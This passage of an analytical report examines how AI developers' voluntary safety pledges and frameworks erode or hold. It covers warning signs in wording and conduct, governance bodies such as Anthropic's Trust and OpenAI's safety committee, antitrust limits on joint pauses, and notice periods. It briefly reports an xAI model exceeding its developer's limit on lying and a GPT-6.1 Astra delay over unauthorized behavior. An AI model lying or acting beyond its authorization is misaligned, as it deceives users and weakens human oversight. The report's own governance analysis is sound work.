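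The prospect of legislation gave the companies another reason to act. The September statements came about seven weeks before the midterm elections, while members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. An expected law also reduces the burden of early restraint, because a company that adopts a safeguard six months before it becomes mandatory bears the extra burden for only six months.

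No incident prompted Anthropic's delay in November, which makes it the best evidence that developers slowed down for reasons besides accidents. The delay came 11 days after the company's record share sale, so Anthropic could afford to wait. OpenAI said its September pause had "a real competitive cost", and Anthropic has also acknowledged that slowing down puts it at a disadvantage.

### Objections to the pledges

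The pledged slowdowns are short, and the companies judge for themselves whether they have kept their pledges. Anthropic decides which of its models advance the frontier and whether six weeks of work has made the next one safe enough to train. Length alone is a poor test of a slowdown, because six weeks could be enough to fix a known security weakness but not for Anthropic to build protection against theft by states, which Karnofsky thought might take a pause of years. A more useful pledge would have named the improvements required before training begins.

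In September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to use regulation against smaller rivals. Anthropic's delay counts in its favor by that standard, because no law required it.

His worry about incumbents applies more to some rules than others. SB 53 does not require companies with revenue below $500 million to write a framework. Compulsory audits would burden small developers more than large ones. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but only 0.01% from one earning $50 billion. A limit on capabilities would instead hold back the leaders first and give others time to catch up.

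The hardest objection to answer is that some developers have promised nothing. Berkowitz saw no similar change of mind in China, and Axios reports that models with freely downloadable weights are closing the gap. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can impose a waiting period on the people who download them. Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones. In the race model by Armstrong and his colleagues, the leader's margin over the runner-up likewise limited its level of safety.

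A lead of several months would leave room for a six-week delay, but not for repeated delays unless Chinese developers slowed down too. The two governments have had some contact. Amodei mentions White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and IFP recommends using talks between the two countries to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. Neither measure restrains a developer yet. The objection is therefore a good argument against a long pause by American companies alone, but a weaker one against brief delays, especially those spent securing models that a foreign government might otherwise steal.

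### Which pledges companies have kept so far

By 5 December 2026 there was little to judge, because most of the pledges were new or had later deadlines.

| Pledge | Made on | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators | 12 September | Amodei says work with them has begun |
| Six companies will form safety teams and hire outside auditors | 29 September, under the accord | Due by 31 December |
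| Minimum standards for internal controls | 29 September, under the accord | Due by 31 January 2027 |
| Anthropic will delay pretraining its next model | 30 November | Under way until at least January |
| Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones | 30 November | Experimental, with no result published |
| OpenAI will accept limits relative to human ability | 30 November, as a proposal for all developers | No limit set |

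The companies did pause in the summer and September, but they had announced no commitment to these pauses beforehand, so they do not count as kept promises. Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators is the only pledge in the table that a company has clearly begun to carry out, and the evidence for it comes from Anthropic's chief executive. Outsiders will also find it hard to confirm the training delay, because a company can start pretraining without their noticing. The evaluators could confirm the start date if Anthropic lets them publish it.

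## Warning signs the cases share

Most pledges developers made in late 2026 are too new to judge. The earlier cases suggest warning signs that outsiders could watch for in the meantime. The table uses Oliver's categories of pressure and gives the time from the first sign the public could have noticed to the change.

| Norm or commitment | Dominant pressure | First visible sign | Time from sign to change | Outcome |
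|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime employment in Japan | Functional: surplus staff | Pioneer's dismissals, January 1993 | About four years, until over half of the listed companies studied had cut staff | Core staff kept their jobs, but the norm reached fewer recruits |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Functional and political: unaffordable safeguards, fear of rivals | Wider escape clause, October 2024 | 16 months | Anthropic dropped the promise and disclosed more |
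| Keeping safeguards whatever rivals do | Political: pressure to innovate | The same escape clause | 6 months, until OpenAI's clause | Several frameworks refer to rivals, but no developer has publicly used such a clause |
| Reporting tests at release | Political and social | Late report on OpenAI's Deep Research, early 2025 | No lasting change | Reports returned and grew longer |
| Bans on military use | Political: a powerful customer | OpenAI deletes "military and warfare", January 2024 | 13 months, until Google dropped its list | Three companies loosened their bans; Anthropic kept two limits and lost defence work |
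| OpenAI's 20% of computing power for safety | Political, inside the company | Sutskever leaves the board, November 2023 | 6 months | OpenAI disbanded the team |
| Peer inspection of nuclear plants | Social: newcomers | Few reactor startups had joined by April 2026 | No change yet | The norm has held for more than forty years |
| Holding back dangerous models in 2026 | Functional, in favor of restraint: accidents | OpenAI reveals the break-in at Hugging Face, July | 4 weeks, until OpenAI announced a pause | Restraint partly returned |

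The four AI commitments that gave way did so within six to sixteen months, much faster than the norm in Japan. A watchdog that compared policies once a year could have missed two of them. Yet the European Union's code requires developers to review their frameworks only every twelve months. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months but changed this in February 2026 to at least every twelve, citing its legal obligations.

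### Signs in the wording

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared twelve pairs of successive frameworks from seven developers, one commitment at a time. Zhu ranked the firmness of each commitment by its verb, with "must" and "will" at the top, followed by "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". In its first framework, for example, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The second left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, a change missing from OpenAI's twelve-item list of changes.

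A developer can also weaken a promise without changing the verb "will", by removing specifics. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version said "from historical rates", which nobody can calculate, though the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Outsiders should therefore also count the numbers, dates and named bodies that disappear. In some cases there is no change in wording to find. Japan's lifetime employment was an unwritten promise, and OpenAI never reworded its promise of 20%.

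Zhu traced 306 significant changes to existing commitments, and 75% of them weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. The earlier versions contained about 540 commitments, so roughly 43% were weakened, removed or moved out, and about as many did not change. Developers also added 173 new ones. The count gives a promise to pause the same weight as the timing of a review, so it measures the direction of change better than how much protection the texts offer.

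Zhu also checked whether developers disclosed these changes in their own accounts of the revisions. Under a strict standard, which requires the account to identify the change and its direction, developers failed to disclose 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Under a looser standard, which requires only a mention of the general subject, they failed to disclose 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers therefore seem about as willing to mention the subject of a weakening as that of a strengthening, but less willing to say that a commitment has become weaker than that it has become stronger. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the independent checks, and no second person coded the texts, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

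One warning sign is widening exceptions, which appeared early in Anthropic's case with the broader escape clause of 2024. Meta took a similar step when it exempted American defence agencies. But Google removed its whole list of forbidden weapons uses without first adding exceptions. An outsider can measure this sign by listing the situations in which each version of a rule does not apply and estimating how likely they are. It also helps to save a copy of every file, because a document can change without a new version number. By late March 2025 Meta had replaced its framework under the same number and deleted "match or" from its description of the models covered, so a model that only equalled the best existing ones apparently no longer counted.

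Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all made commitments that depended on what rivals did. Such a condition is not always a step towards abandoning the commitment, since Google DeepMind removed its broadest one after seven months. Nuclear operators have no such conditions, because INPO inspects each plant regardless of the state of the others. For each clause, an outsider can record how many rivals must lapse before it applies, who confirms that they have, and what the developer must do if it can't find out. The last is easy to overlook, but it changed in Anthropic's policy. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy started from strong safeguards, which the company could lower if rivals had weaker ones. The new policy starts with weaker safeguards and adds more if rivals do or if Anthropic has a clear lead. When evidence about rivals is missing, the new policy therefore favors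 going ahead, where the old one favored caution.

### Signs in conduct

Missed deadlines are common, and the warning sign is a lack of response to them. Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro brought complaints from reporters and legislators, and the norm survived. In August 2025, an xAI model exceeded the company's own limit on lying, and xAI released it anyway. Ten months later, xAI replaced the limit with general language about acceptable risk and gave no explanation. OpenAI set no yearly deadlines for the computing power it promised, so it could not miss one.

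Outsiders can track how many days pass between a model's release and its safety report, and any correction, fine or formal complaint that follows. California's AI safety law makes such records carry more weight. In September 2026, the Midas Project said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control, and might have broken that law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

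A shift in the burden of proof is harder to observe. Anthropic treated doubt about its biological threshold in 2025 as a reason to add safeguards, but did not do the same with its growing doubt about a research threshold in 2026. Because the thresholds were different, the contrast is at most weak evidence of a shift. The burden did not shift at Peach Bottom, where the utility had to convince the regulator before restarting the plant. The best available way to measure a shift is to find every inconclusive test in a developer's system cards and record whether the developer added protection or went ahead without it, though developers may leave such tests out.

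Meta's 2026 revision shows why the written rule and the burden of proof should be checked separately. Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and said so in its list of changes. But it still requires "strong additional evidence" that the mitigations work before releasing such a model.

People who defended safety norms left OpenAI before it disbanded its Superalignment team, but departures explain little about Anthropic's change of policy. Departures can also be a good sign, as at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, where new managers took over before the restart. Outsiders could compare how quickly safety staff and other employees leave. They could also check how many of the contributors acknowledged in some safety frameworks still work at the company.

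The remaining sign is a respected company breaking a norm without being criticized. OpenAI deleted its ban on military use in 2024 and faced far less protest than Google had from its staff in 2018. Meta and Google loosened their own rules within thirteen months. This sign can appear late. In Japan the most admired companies were among the last to cut staff, so anyone waiting for them to do it would have noticed very late that companies had found safety in numbers. Respected AI companies have also published safety reports late, but people criticized them, so the sign was absent in that case.

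In *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, Simmons and Jo (2019) suggest a way to measure such reactions. They assess norms in international criminal law by the beliefs, public statements and actions of many kinds of actors, including some outside government. For AI, these would include rival developers, customers, investors, legislators and employees. After each breach, an observer could note which groups objected and whether they called it a breach. If fewer groups object each time a similar breach occurs, the norm is probably weakening.

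### Disputes about how a norm applies and whether it is right

International relations researchers have studied when such arguments weaken a norm and when they strengthen it. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, separate disputes over a norm's application from disputes over its validity. People who argue about application accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a situation or what it requires there, while people who dispute its validity say nobody should have to follow it.

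One example of a dispute over application concerns the responsibility to protect, a principle that UN members adopted in 2005. It says that other countries should act when a state fails to protect its people from crimes such as genocide. After a cyclone struck Myanmar and its rulers refused foreign help, France's foreign minister wanted to invoke the principle. Other governments disagreed, and the argument made it clearer that the principle does not cover natural disasters alone.

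The International Whaling Commission banned commercial whaling in 1982. Japan at first defended its catches as research, which the rules allowed, and so accepted the ban in principle. During the 1990s, however, whaling countries and their allies increasingly argued that the ban itself was unjustified, partly because some whale species were no longer endangered. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann blame this shift on sanctions and aggressive campaigns that the whaling countries thought unfair, and on the lack of any body that could settle disputes.

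Commercial whaling had barely increased by 2012, when Norway and Iceland caught 516 minke whales, a small hunt by historical standards. Open attacks on the norm against it therefore came well before widespread breaches. Japan eventually left the International Whaling Commission and resumed commercial whaling in 2019. In *International Norm Disputes* (2023), Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues studied six cases and found the same link between disputes over validity and weaker norms. In the four modern cases, challengers began attacking the norm itself because they saw international institutions as unfair. In the two historical cases, privateering and the slave trade, the challengers' power mattered more.

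This distinction fits two of the AI cases well. Google argued that a public model was only a preview, and OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Both companies disputed how the reporting norm applied, and the norm survived. In the other case, Anthropic had given up its promise to stop alone. Jared Kaplan disputed the validity of that promise when he said that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors raced ahead. Two cases with known outcomes are a weak test of the theory, but they suggest that outsiders should pay close attention when executives stop claiming to comply with a rule and start calling it unreasonable.

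Governments that argue about a treaty have to answer each other, whereas a developer usually interprets its own framework and can then release the model. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann accept that disputes over application also weaken a norm if they never end. In *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, Lesch (2023) uses the ban on torture to argue that violations can develop a norm when international institutions judge them. California did something similar by passing a law that defines deployment broadly enough to include previews like Google's.

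Nobody has the authority to settle many AI disputes. Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, found that opponents of a norm tend to challenge it by breaching it when it is not part of an international system of negotiation. AI companies have no comparable system for most of their voluntary promises, so an outsider who looks only for open criticism of a norm may miss a challenge to it.

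### A test for revision or erosion

Weakening the text of a safety policy can still be a sensible correction. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company may simplify its public document while improving what it does internally. Four questions help to distinguish sensible revision from erosion.

The most important question is whether protection falls. Readers can check this by comparing what the old and new rules would have required the company to do with the same model. Another question is whether the company published its reasons and evidence before the change, when critics could still influence it. A replacement rule is as strong as the old one if it could make the company do something burdensome that it would rather avoid. Outsiders also need enough information to check the answers. The table applies these questions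 to Anthropic's version 3.0 and to xAI's limit on lying.

| Question | Anthropic's promise to pause, February 2026 | xAI's limit on lying, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does protection fall? | Not for existing safeguards, but it does for future ones | Yes, though the old limit was lax |
| Were reasons and evidence published first? | Reasons on the day of the change, with limited evidence | None |
| Does something of equal strength replace the rule? | No. The new duties are mostly to disclose | No. General criteria replace a number |
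| Can outsiders check? | More than before, but mainly from Anthropic's own reports | They can run the same test, but have no limit to compare the result with |

xAI's change looks like erosion on every count. The company may have had a good reason, since a limit that lets a model lie in almost half of the test cases is not much of a safeguard. But a company that drops a poor measure for good reasons can easily say so and put a better one in its place.

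Anthropic's reporting rules are a real improvement, but its promise to hold back has eroded. Karnofsky (2026) says in *responsible scaling policy v3* that one of the original goals was to create "forcing functions" that made developers work urgently on safeguards. If the new Roadmap does this better, as he expects, the replacement will be stronger than it looks.

Anthropic's explanation was also incomplete, despite its length. Zhu counted 86 significant changes in version 3.0, and the explanation did not mention even the general subject of 27 of them. One of those 27 removed a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five smaller revisions, but not for this one.

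To pass the test, a company could run the old and new procedures on the same model, publish both results a month before the change, and let an outside evaluator comment. Doing this for every edit would be a burden, so it should be required only when a rule becomes weaker. The test covers only rules, not conduct, so it would not detect restraint such as Anthropic's delay of Mythos.

### How often the signs mislead

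Most of these cases attract attention because a norm failed or seemed about to fail. This selection makes any sign that came before a failure look more reliable than it is, since the same sign may be common where norms survive. Zhu's data suggest that some signs are very common. All twelve revisions weakened at least one commitment, so treating any weakening as a warning sign would have flagged every revision.

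Suppose a watchdog follows 100 commitments, of which companies will abandon 20 within two years. A warning sign appears before 80% of the abandonments, but also in 40% of the commitments that survive. If the watchdog predicts abandonment whenever it sees the sign, it will be right 16 times out of 48, or one time in three. If it waits for two such signs that occur independently, it will be right half the time but miss more than a third of the abandonments. These percentages are invented for illustration, because nobody has measured the real ones.

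Hindsight can also make warning signs seem clearer than they were. Sutskever's departure from OpenAI's board now looks like a warning about computing power, but in November 2023 it looked like the end of a fight over who should run the company. Observers could guard against this by publishing their predictions. For instance, they could list now which pledges they expect companies to weaken by the end of 2027 and which signs they are relying on, then count the failures and false alarms.

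Researchers on international norms have also raised false alarms. In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) re-examined four norms that scholars had declared dead or dying, including the bans on torture and on unrestricted submarine warfare. They found that the norms had changed, been replaced or lost their relevance, and they argue that breaches are a poor measure of a norm's strength. In their view, norms recover because they are part of larger structures of related rules. This is less reassuring for AI practices because, as Aksom would object, they were never institutionalized. Still, safety reports returned after the lapses of 2025, which is a good reason not to declare a norm dead after a few breaches.

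### Which signs come early enough

Changes in a policy's wording are the most useful warning sign. Readers can see wider exceptions, weaker verbs, missing numbers and conditions about rivals on the day a company publishes its new policy, often before any model depends on them. After Anthropic widened its escape clause, critics had sixteen months to ask for a narrower clause or an outside judge.

Missed deadlines usually appear after a model is already in use, but early enough to affect the next release. Staff departures are visible within days, but outsiders rarely know what they mean until someone explains them. A shift in the burden of proof may stay hidden inside the company until an accident, lawsuit or former employee reveals it, as the Challenger disaster did at NASA.

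The last warning sign to appear is silence after a breach. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann consider a norm to be eroding when breaches become widespread and people no longer call them breaches. The norm has already gone by the time a leading developer can release a powerful model without a safety report and nobody asks where it is.

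## Supports that made norms hold

Warning signs are useful only if somebody can act on them. Critics noticed when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and when OpenAI deleted its ban on military use, but they could not reverse either decision. Norms lasted longer when they had structural support, such as a law, an outside auditor or a shared insurer, that made them harder to abandon. Each kind of support counters different pressures.

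| Support | Pressure it counters | Main test so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Functional and political: rivals must bear the same cost | Dismissal law in Japan | Helped the norm hold for established staff |
| Outside auditors | Political, inside: managers read rules in their own favor | Inspections at Peach Bottom | Failed until the regulator closed the plant |
| Shared liability or insurance | Functional: safeguards cost more than they earn | The nuclear operators' joint insurer | Held, alongside inspection and regulation; absent in AI |
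| Reciprocal promises | Political, outside: pressure to innovate | Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals | No known use yet |
| Protected dissent | Social and political: a norm's defenders leave or fall silent | Engineers' objections to the Challenger launch | Failed; newer legal protection in AI is untested |
| Boards and trusts | Political, inside: product staff outweigh safety staff | OpenAI's board in November 2023 | Failed; no known block of a release since |

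### Laws, auditors, insurers and dissenters

A law that makes both companies in the two-company example test their models raises each one's score from 2 to 3, and neither has to trust the other. It also reduces the safety in numbers that companies gain when many others have already broken a norm. A Japanese judge, for example, could apply the same standard to a late dismissal as to an early one. But a law supports only what its text covers. Californian and European rules probably helped safety reports survive, but California's law did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

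An outside auditor, rather than the developer, could decide what a word in the developer's rules means. The auditor would also need some power, which Peach Bottom's inspectors lacked. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett and colleagues recommend evaluators who can get access without a developer's cooperation, take no money from it, and can publish what they find. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents independently of the regulator and the industry. METR cannot get access without a developer's cooperation. An AI evaluator's job is also harder than a crash investigator's, because the evaluator must judge a danger before anything has gone wrong.

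The nuclear operators' insurer charged lower premiums for well-run plants, so a safeguard could partly pay for itself. Insurance like this would help most when a company still believes in a safeguard but can no longer afford it.

Protecting dissent keeps a norm's defenders at the company and willing to speak. Engineers warned against the Challenger launch, and managers overruled them in a single evening. Barkett and colleagues would require a company to record each safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it to someone outside the chain of command that wants to launch. Under that rule, NASA's managers would have had to write down their evidence that the seals would work in freezing weather, and they had very little. But a written answer doesn't give the objector any power. The reports of sleeping operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant had an effect only after they reached the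 federal regulator.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Boards and trusts are meant to give people who do not profit from a launch some power over those who do. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to show how this differs from an ordinary company. Musk offered far more than Twitter's advisers thought it was worth, so its directors could hardly have refused, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. This legal form protects directors who choose restraint, but it does not require them to, and experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic still has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society,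 according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to influence that choice. The Trust has seats for five trustees, who hold no stock in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the company's outside lawyers on the project, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the Trust would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time. It now elects and removes four of the seven directors.

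Anthropic (2026) describes the Trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", but the check is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus for the company's share sale in November states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees choose directors and give advice. To stop a release that management wanted, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the model could be public before the new directors had met. The board's role is also uncertain. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit mandate for the board to have the final say on a dangerous model.

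Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss version of a Wall Street Journal report, nevertheless describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. The clearest public example is in Anthropic's safety policy, which requires the Trust to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk. But Anthropic can rewrite that policy, as it did in February, so this power is less secure than the right to elect directors.

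The Trust can also lose its majority when one of its seats is empty. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), on 7 October 2026 the Trust had filled only three of its four board seats, other shareholders had chosen three directors, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. If the two groups of directors had split, he would have decided the vote.

Since the share sale, the seven founders have also held a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters outside the Trust's control, including the election of the other three directors. Impatient investors therefore cannot outvote founders who want a delay, but the share does nothing if the founders themselves want to hurry. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders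 remain in the company that holds it. It also offers no protection from creditors. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic has agreed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and a long pause would leave it with less new revenue to pay for them.

In June 2026, before the share sale, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust. The exact procedure is hard to check because the trust agreement is not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trustees. If he is right, the Trust can restrain management only while either the founders or enough of the staff accept its judgement. Many AI company employees own stock, so they would lose money if a delay lowered its price.

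Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety. In October its four members were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Their backgrounds matter less if they use their power to request outside reviews, since they can understand experts' findings without being experts themselves, but they would have to know when to request a review. Anthropic's founders helped to choose the first trustees, and Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

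### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has a more direct power over releases. In a memorandum with California's attorney general, OpenAI agreed that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. The foundation also controls OpenAI's business, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. It owns only 26% of the business but can appoint and remove all its directors.

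The committee already had much of this authority. OpenAI had announced earlier that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company addressed safety concerns. The memorandum helps mainly because OpenAI made the commitment to a state official and can't simply edit it the way it can edit its Preparedness Framework. But the attorneys general who oversaw the restructuring could agree to new terms. One critic told Fortune he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to when it tried to go public.

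Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee has to step in to stop a release, so its independence is important. The chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits only on the foundation's board. In November 2025 the committee's other three members also sat on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the foundation mainly giving out grants. But she worries about the shared directors because "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

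A staff revolt and investor pressure reversed Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023, which suggests a limit on directors' power that no memorandum can remove. The directors could not overrule a chief executive whom most employees supported. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a safety concern, had led to the dismissal, so the episode doesn't show whether directors could block a dangerous model. Stopping one release would provoke less resistance than removing Altman, but a committee that expected a similar revolt might still hesitate to do it.

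### Whether either body has blocked a release

There is no public evidence that the Trust or OpenAI's committee has ever blocked a release. In November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether his committee had halted or changed one, because its proceedings are confidential (Fortune, 2025).

The closest candidate came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was concerned about unauthorized behavior. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's researchers had raised the concerns. Saachi Jain, who runs OpenAI's safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont's account does not mention the committee. Amodei likewise presented Anthropic's delay of its next model in November as the company's own decision.

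This silence could mean that neither body has ever objected, or that management delays a model after a private warning, making a formal order unnecessary. Each body could help outsiders tell the difference without revealing secrets by publishing a yearly count of the releases it reviewed, the changes it requested and the requests that management refused. If the counts stayed at zero for several years while the company reported serious incidents, the body would probably not be much of a check.

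### Promises that depend on rivals

A board can make only its own company hold back. A reciprocal promise ("we will if they will") is meant to get a rival to hold back too. Suppose the two companies in the earlier example each promise to test if the other does, and something makes them keep their word. Then neither can end up testing alone, which is worth only 1. Each gets 3 if both promise and 2 if either refuses, so neither loses by promising.

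Without enforcement the promise fails, because a company that secretly skips its tests while its rival keeps its word gets 4 points instead of 3. To make cheating unprofitable, the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught must exceed that 1-point gain. The penalty must therefore be more than 2 points if inspectors catch half of all cheats, and more than 10 if they catch one in ten. With better verification, a regulator that can impose only small fines can still deter cheating.

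Someone also has to impose the penalty. In the model by Han and colleagues, punishing a player who breaks a promise slows the punisher down too, so some players keep their own promises but leave the punishing to others. An AI developer has a similar reason not to complain about a competitor, because complaining takes time and may provoke a complaint in return. An outside institution avoids this problem because it isn't in the race.

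A promise that takes effect only when every developer joins gives each one a veto. If each of five developers independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is about 59%. Developers could instead agree to start keeping the promise once most of the leading ones had joined, though the holdouts would gain an advantage.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus presented most of its plan for a slower pace as something the whole industry would have to do together. Five weeks later, the company delayed its next model on its own. A company that makes its larger promises conditional on its rivals can evidently still show some restraint alone. The conditional promises matter more for a pause of many months, which no company seems willing to begin without its rivals.

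### How antitrust law treats a joint pause

American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and courts usually judge them by a "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat some agreements, including those between competitors to limit output, as illegal in themselves, generally without considering the benefits. Selling fewer models or delaying them could count as limiting output.

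Felstead applies these rules to a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who study AI governance. Under their plan, if a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause work on it, and other developers would pause similar work until adequate safeguards were in place. The legal risk depends on how the companies coordinate.

| How developers pause | What they agree with one another | Felstead's view of the legal risk |
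|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | Nothing | Low, because the law requires an agreement |
| They sign a contract to pause together | To stop when any member's model fails | Considerable, because a court may condemn it as a limit on output |
| Each signs separately with the same auditor | Nothing directly, but each will stop if a rival's model fails | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests help |
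| A law requires the pause | Nothing | None |

The contract would best reassure each company that its rivals were also stopping, but it carries the greatest legal risk. Pausing alone is legally safe but exposes the company to competition. Anthropic's published promise to match careful rivals is probably closer to a decision made alone, since no competitor had to accept it. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat tacit coordination as an agreement. The endorsements of a slower pace by four company leaders in September 2026 therefore do not seem illegal in themselves, although a plaintiff could cite them as evidence of a private deal.

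OpenAI's charter shows how easily a safety promise can raise antitrust concerns. The company promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and the two would then have an agreement that might limit output.

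Official encouragement only partly reduces the antitrust risk. State attorneys general and private companies can also bring antitrust cases, so even a supportive federal government could not guarantee that developers wouldn't be sued. The White House accord is voluntary, so it doesn't give companies the protection that a legal requirement would. A statute that required every frontier developer to pause under the same conditions would remove the antitrust problem and most of the competitive disadvantage of restraint. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists a similar arrangement among the company's goals, in which industry norms sustain safe practice and regulators enforce it.

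### When several supports fail together

Having several supports helps less if the same event can remove them all. Suppose two supports each have a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1% of years. But if half of each support's failures come from a shared cause, such as a change of government, both fail in about 5% of years.

The federal government would normally enforce AI safety rules, but the dispute over Anthropic's military limits arose because its Defense Department, a customer, wanted two safety limits removed. The same administration later set the deadlines for outside audits under the White House accord, so a developer that expects to refuse a future military request has reason to worry about how federal officials might use an audit of its weaknesses. The courts gave Anthropic partial protection because they did not depend on the contract.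 A state or European regulator could be similarly independent.

California's AI safety law and the memorandum that protects OpenAI's committee are a less obvious example of supports that could weaken together, because both depend on the state's attorney general, whose office enforces the law and is a party to the memorandum. A future attorney general who wanted to attract AI companies could enforce the law lightly and also agree to loosen the memorandum.

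Regulators can also come to share a company's outlook without a change of government. Barkett and colleagues recount that before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, decades of successful cooperation had replaced independent checking of the company's work. Managers at the aviation regulator overruled their own engineers' concerns about the aircraft's certification. Boeing's internal checks and the regulator's external ones then failed for much the same reason. Even a large number of AI evaluators could follow this pattern if they depend on the same developers for money, access and future jobs.

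### Rigid rules and notice periods

Strong supports may also keep a bad rule in place. If a 2023 law had adopted the ambiguous thresholds in Anthropic's old policy, the company would have had to wait for legislators to correct them.

Han and colleagues connect this worry to what technology scholars call the double bind. Early on, nobody knows a technology's effects well enough to write good rules for it, and by the time the effects are clear, the technology is hard to control. Regulators cannot measure the risk precisely, so a rigid rule will sometimes block useful work. But they also can't be sure a rule is too strict, which is a reason to be careful about removing one.

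A good compromise is to let a developer tighten a safety rule immediately but require notice before it loosens one. The developer would publish the new wording with its reasons and evidence, then follow the old rule for a fixed period while outsiders responded. California's law, by contrast, lets a developer explain a change after making it.

If Anthropic had given 60 days' notice of version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, its old policy would have applied until 25 April and covered the decision to give selected partners access to Mythos, which Anthropic revealed on 7 April. The delay would also have given the company time to answer critics who thought it was dropping the promise for competitive reasons. More generally, a notice period stops a developer from weakening a rule in the same week a rival launches a stronger model.

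Advance notice has drawbacks. Competitors might guess from a proposed change that a model was nearly ready. A rule might also turn out to be dangerous, for instance if it delayed a fix for a security flaw. In such cases an outside evaluator could approve an immediate exception, and the developer could publish the details once the danger had passed. Small corrections should not need 60 days' notice, so the evaluator would also have to decide which changes weaken a rule. Developers could not safely decide this themselves, because their own lists of changes have often omitted ones that weakened rules.

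Barkett and colleagues suggest that companies run a "pre-mortem" before deployment, in which staff imagine that the model has caused a disaster and identify the decisions that led to it. A developer could do the same before loosening a rule, and publish the results with its reasons for the change. This would make it harder to justify the change only by pointing to the absence of past accidents.

A company that gives 60 days' notice before weakening a safety policy could still hear objections and then do what it had planned. A notice period would be much stronger if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's safety committee had to approve any weakening at the end of it. Companies now release models too quickly for trustees and outside directors to judge each one well. They could more realistically judge a few policy changes a year, with two months to read the evidence and hear objections.
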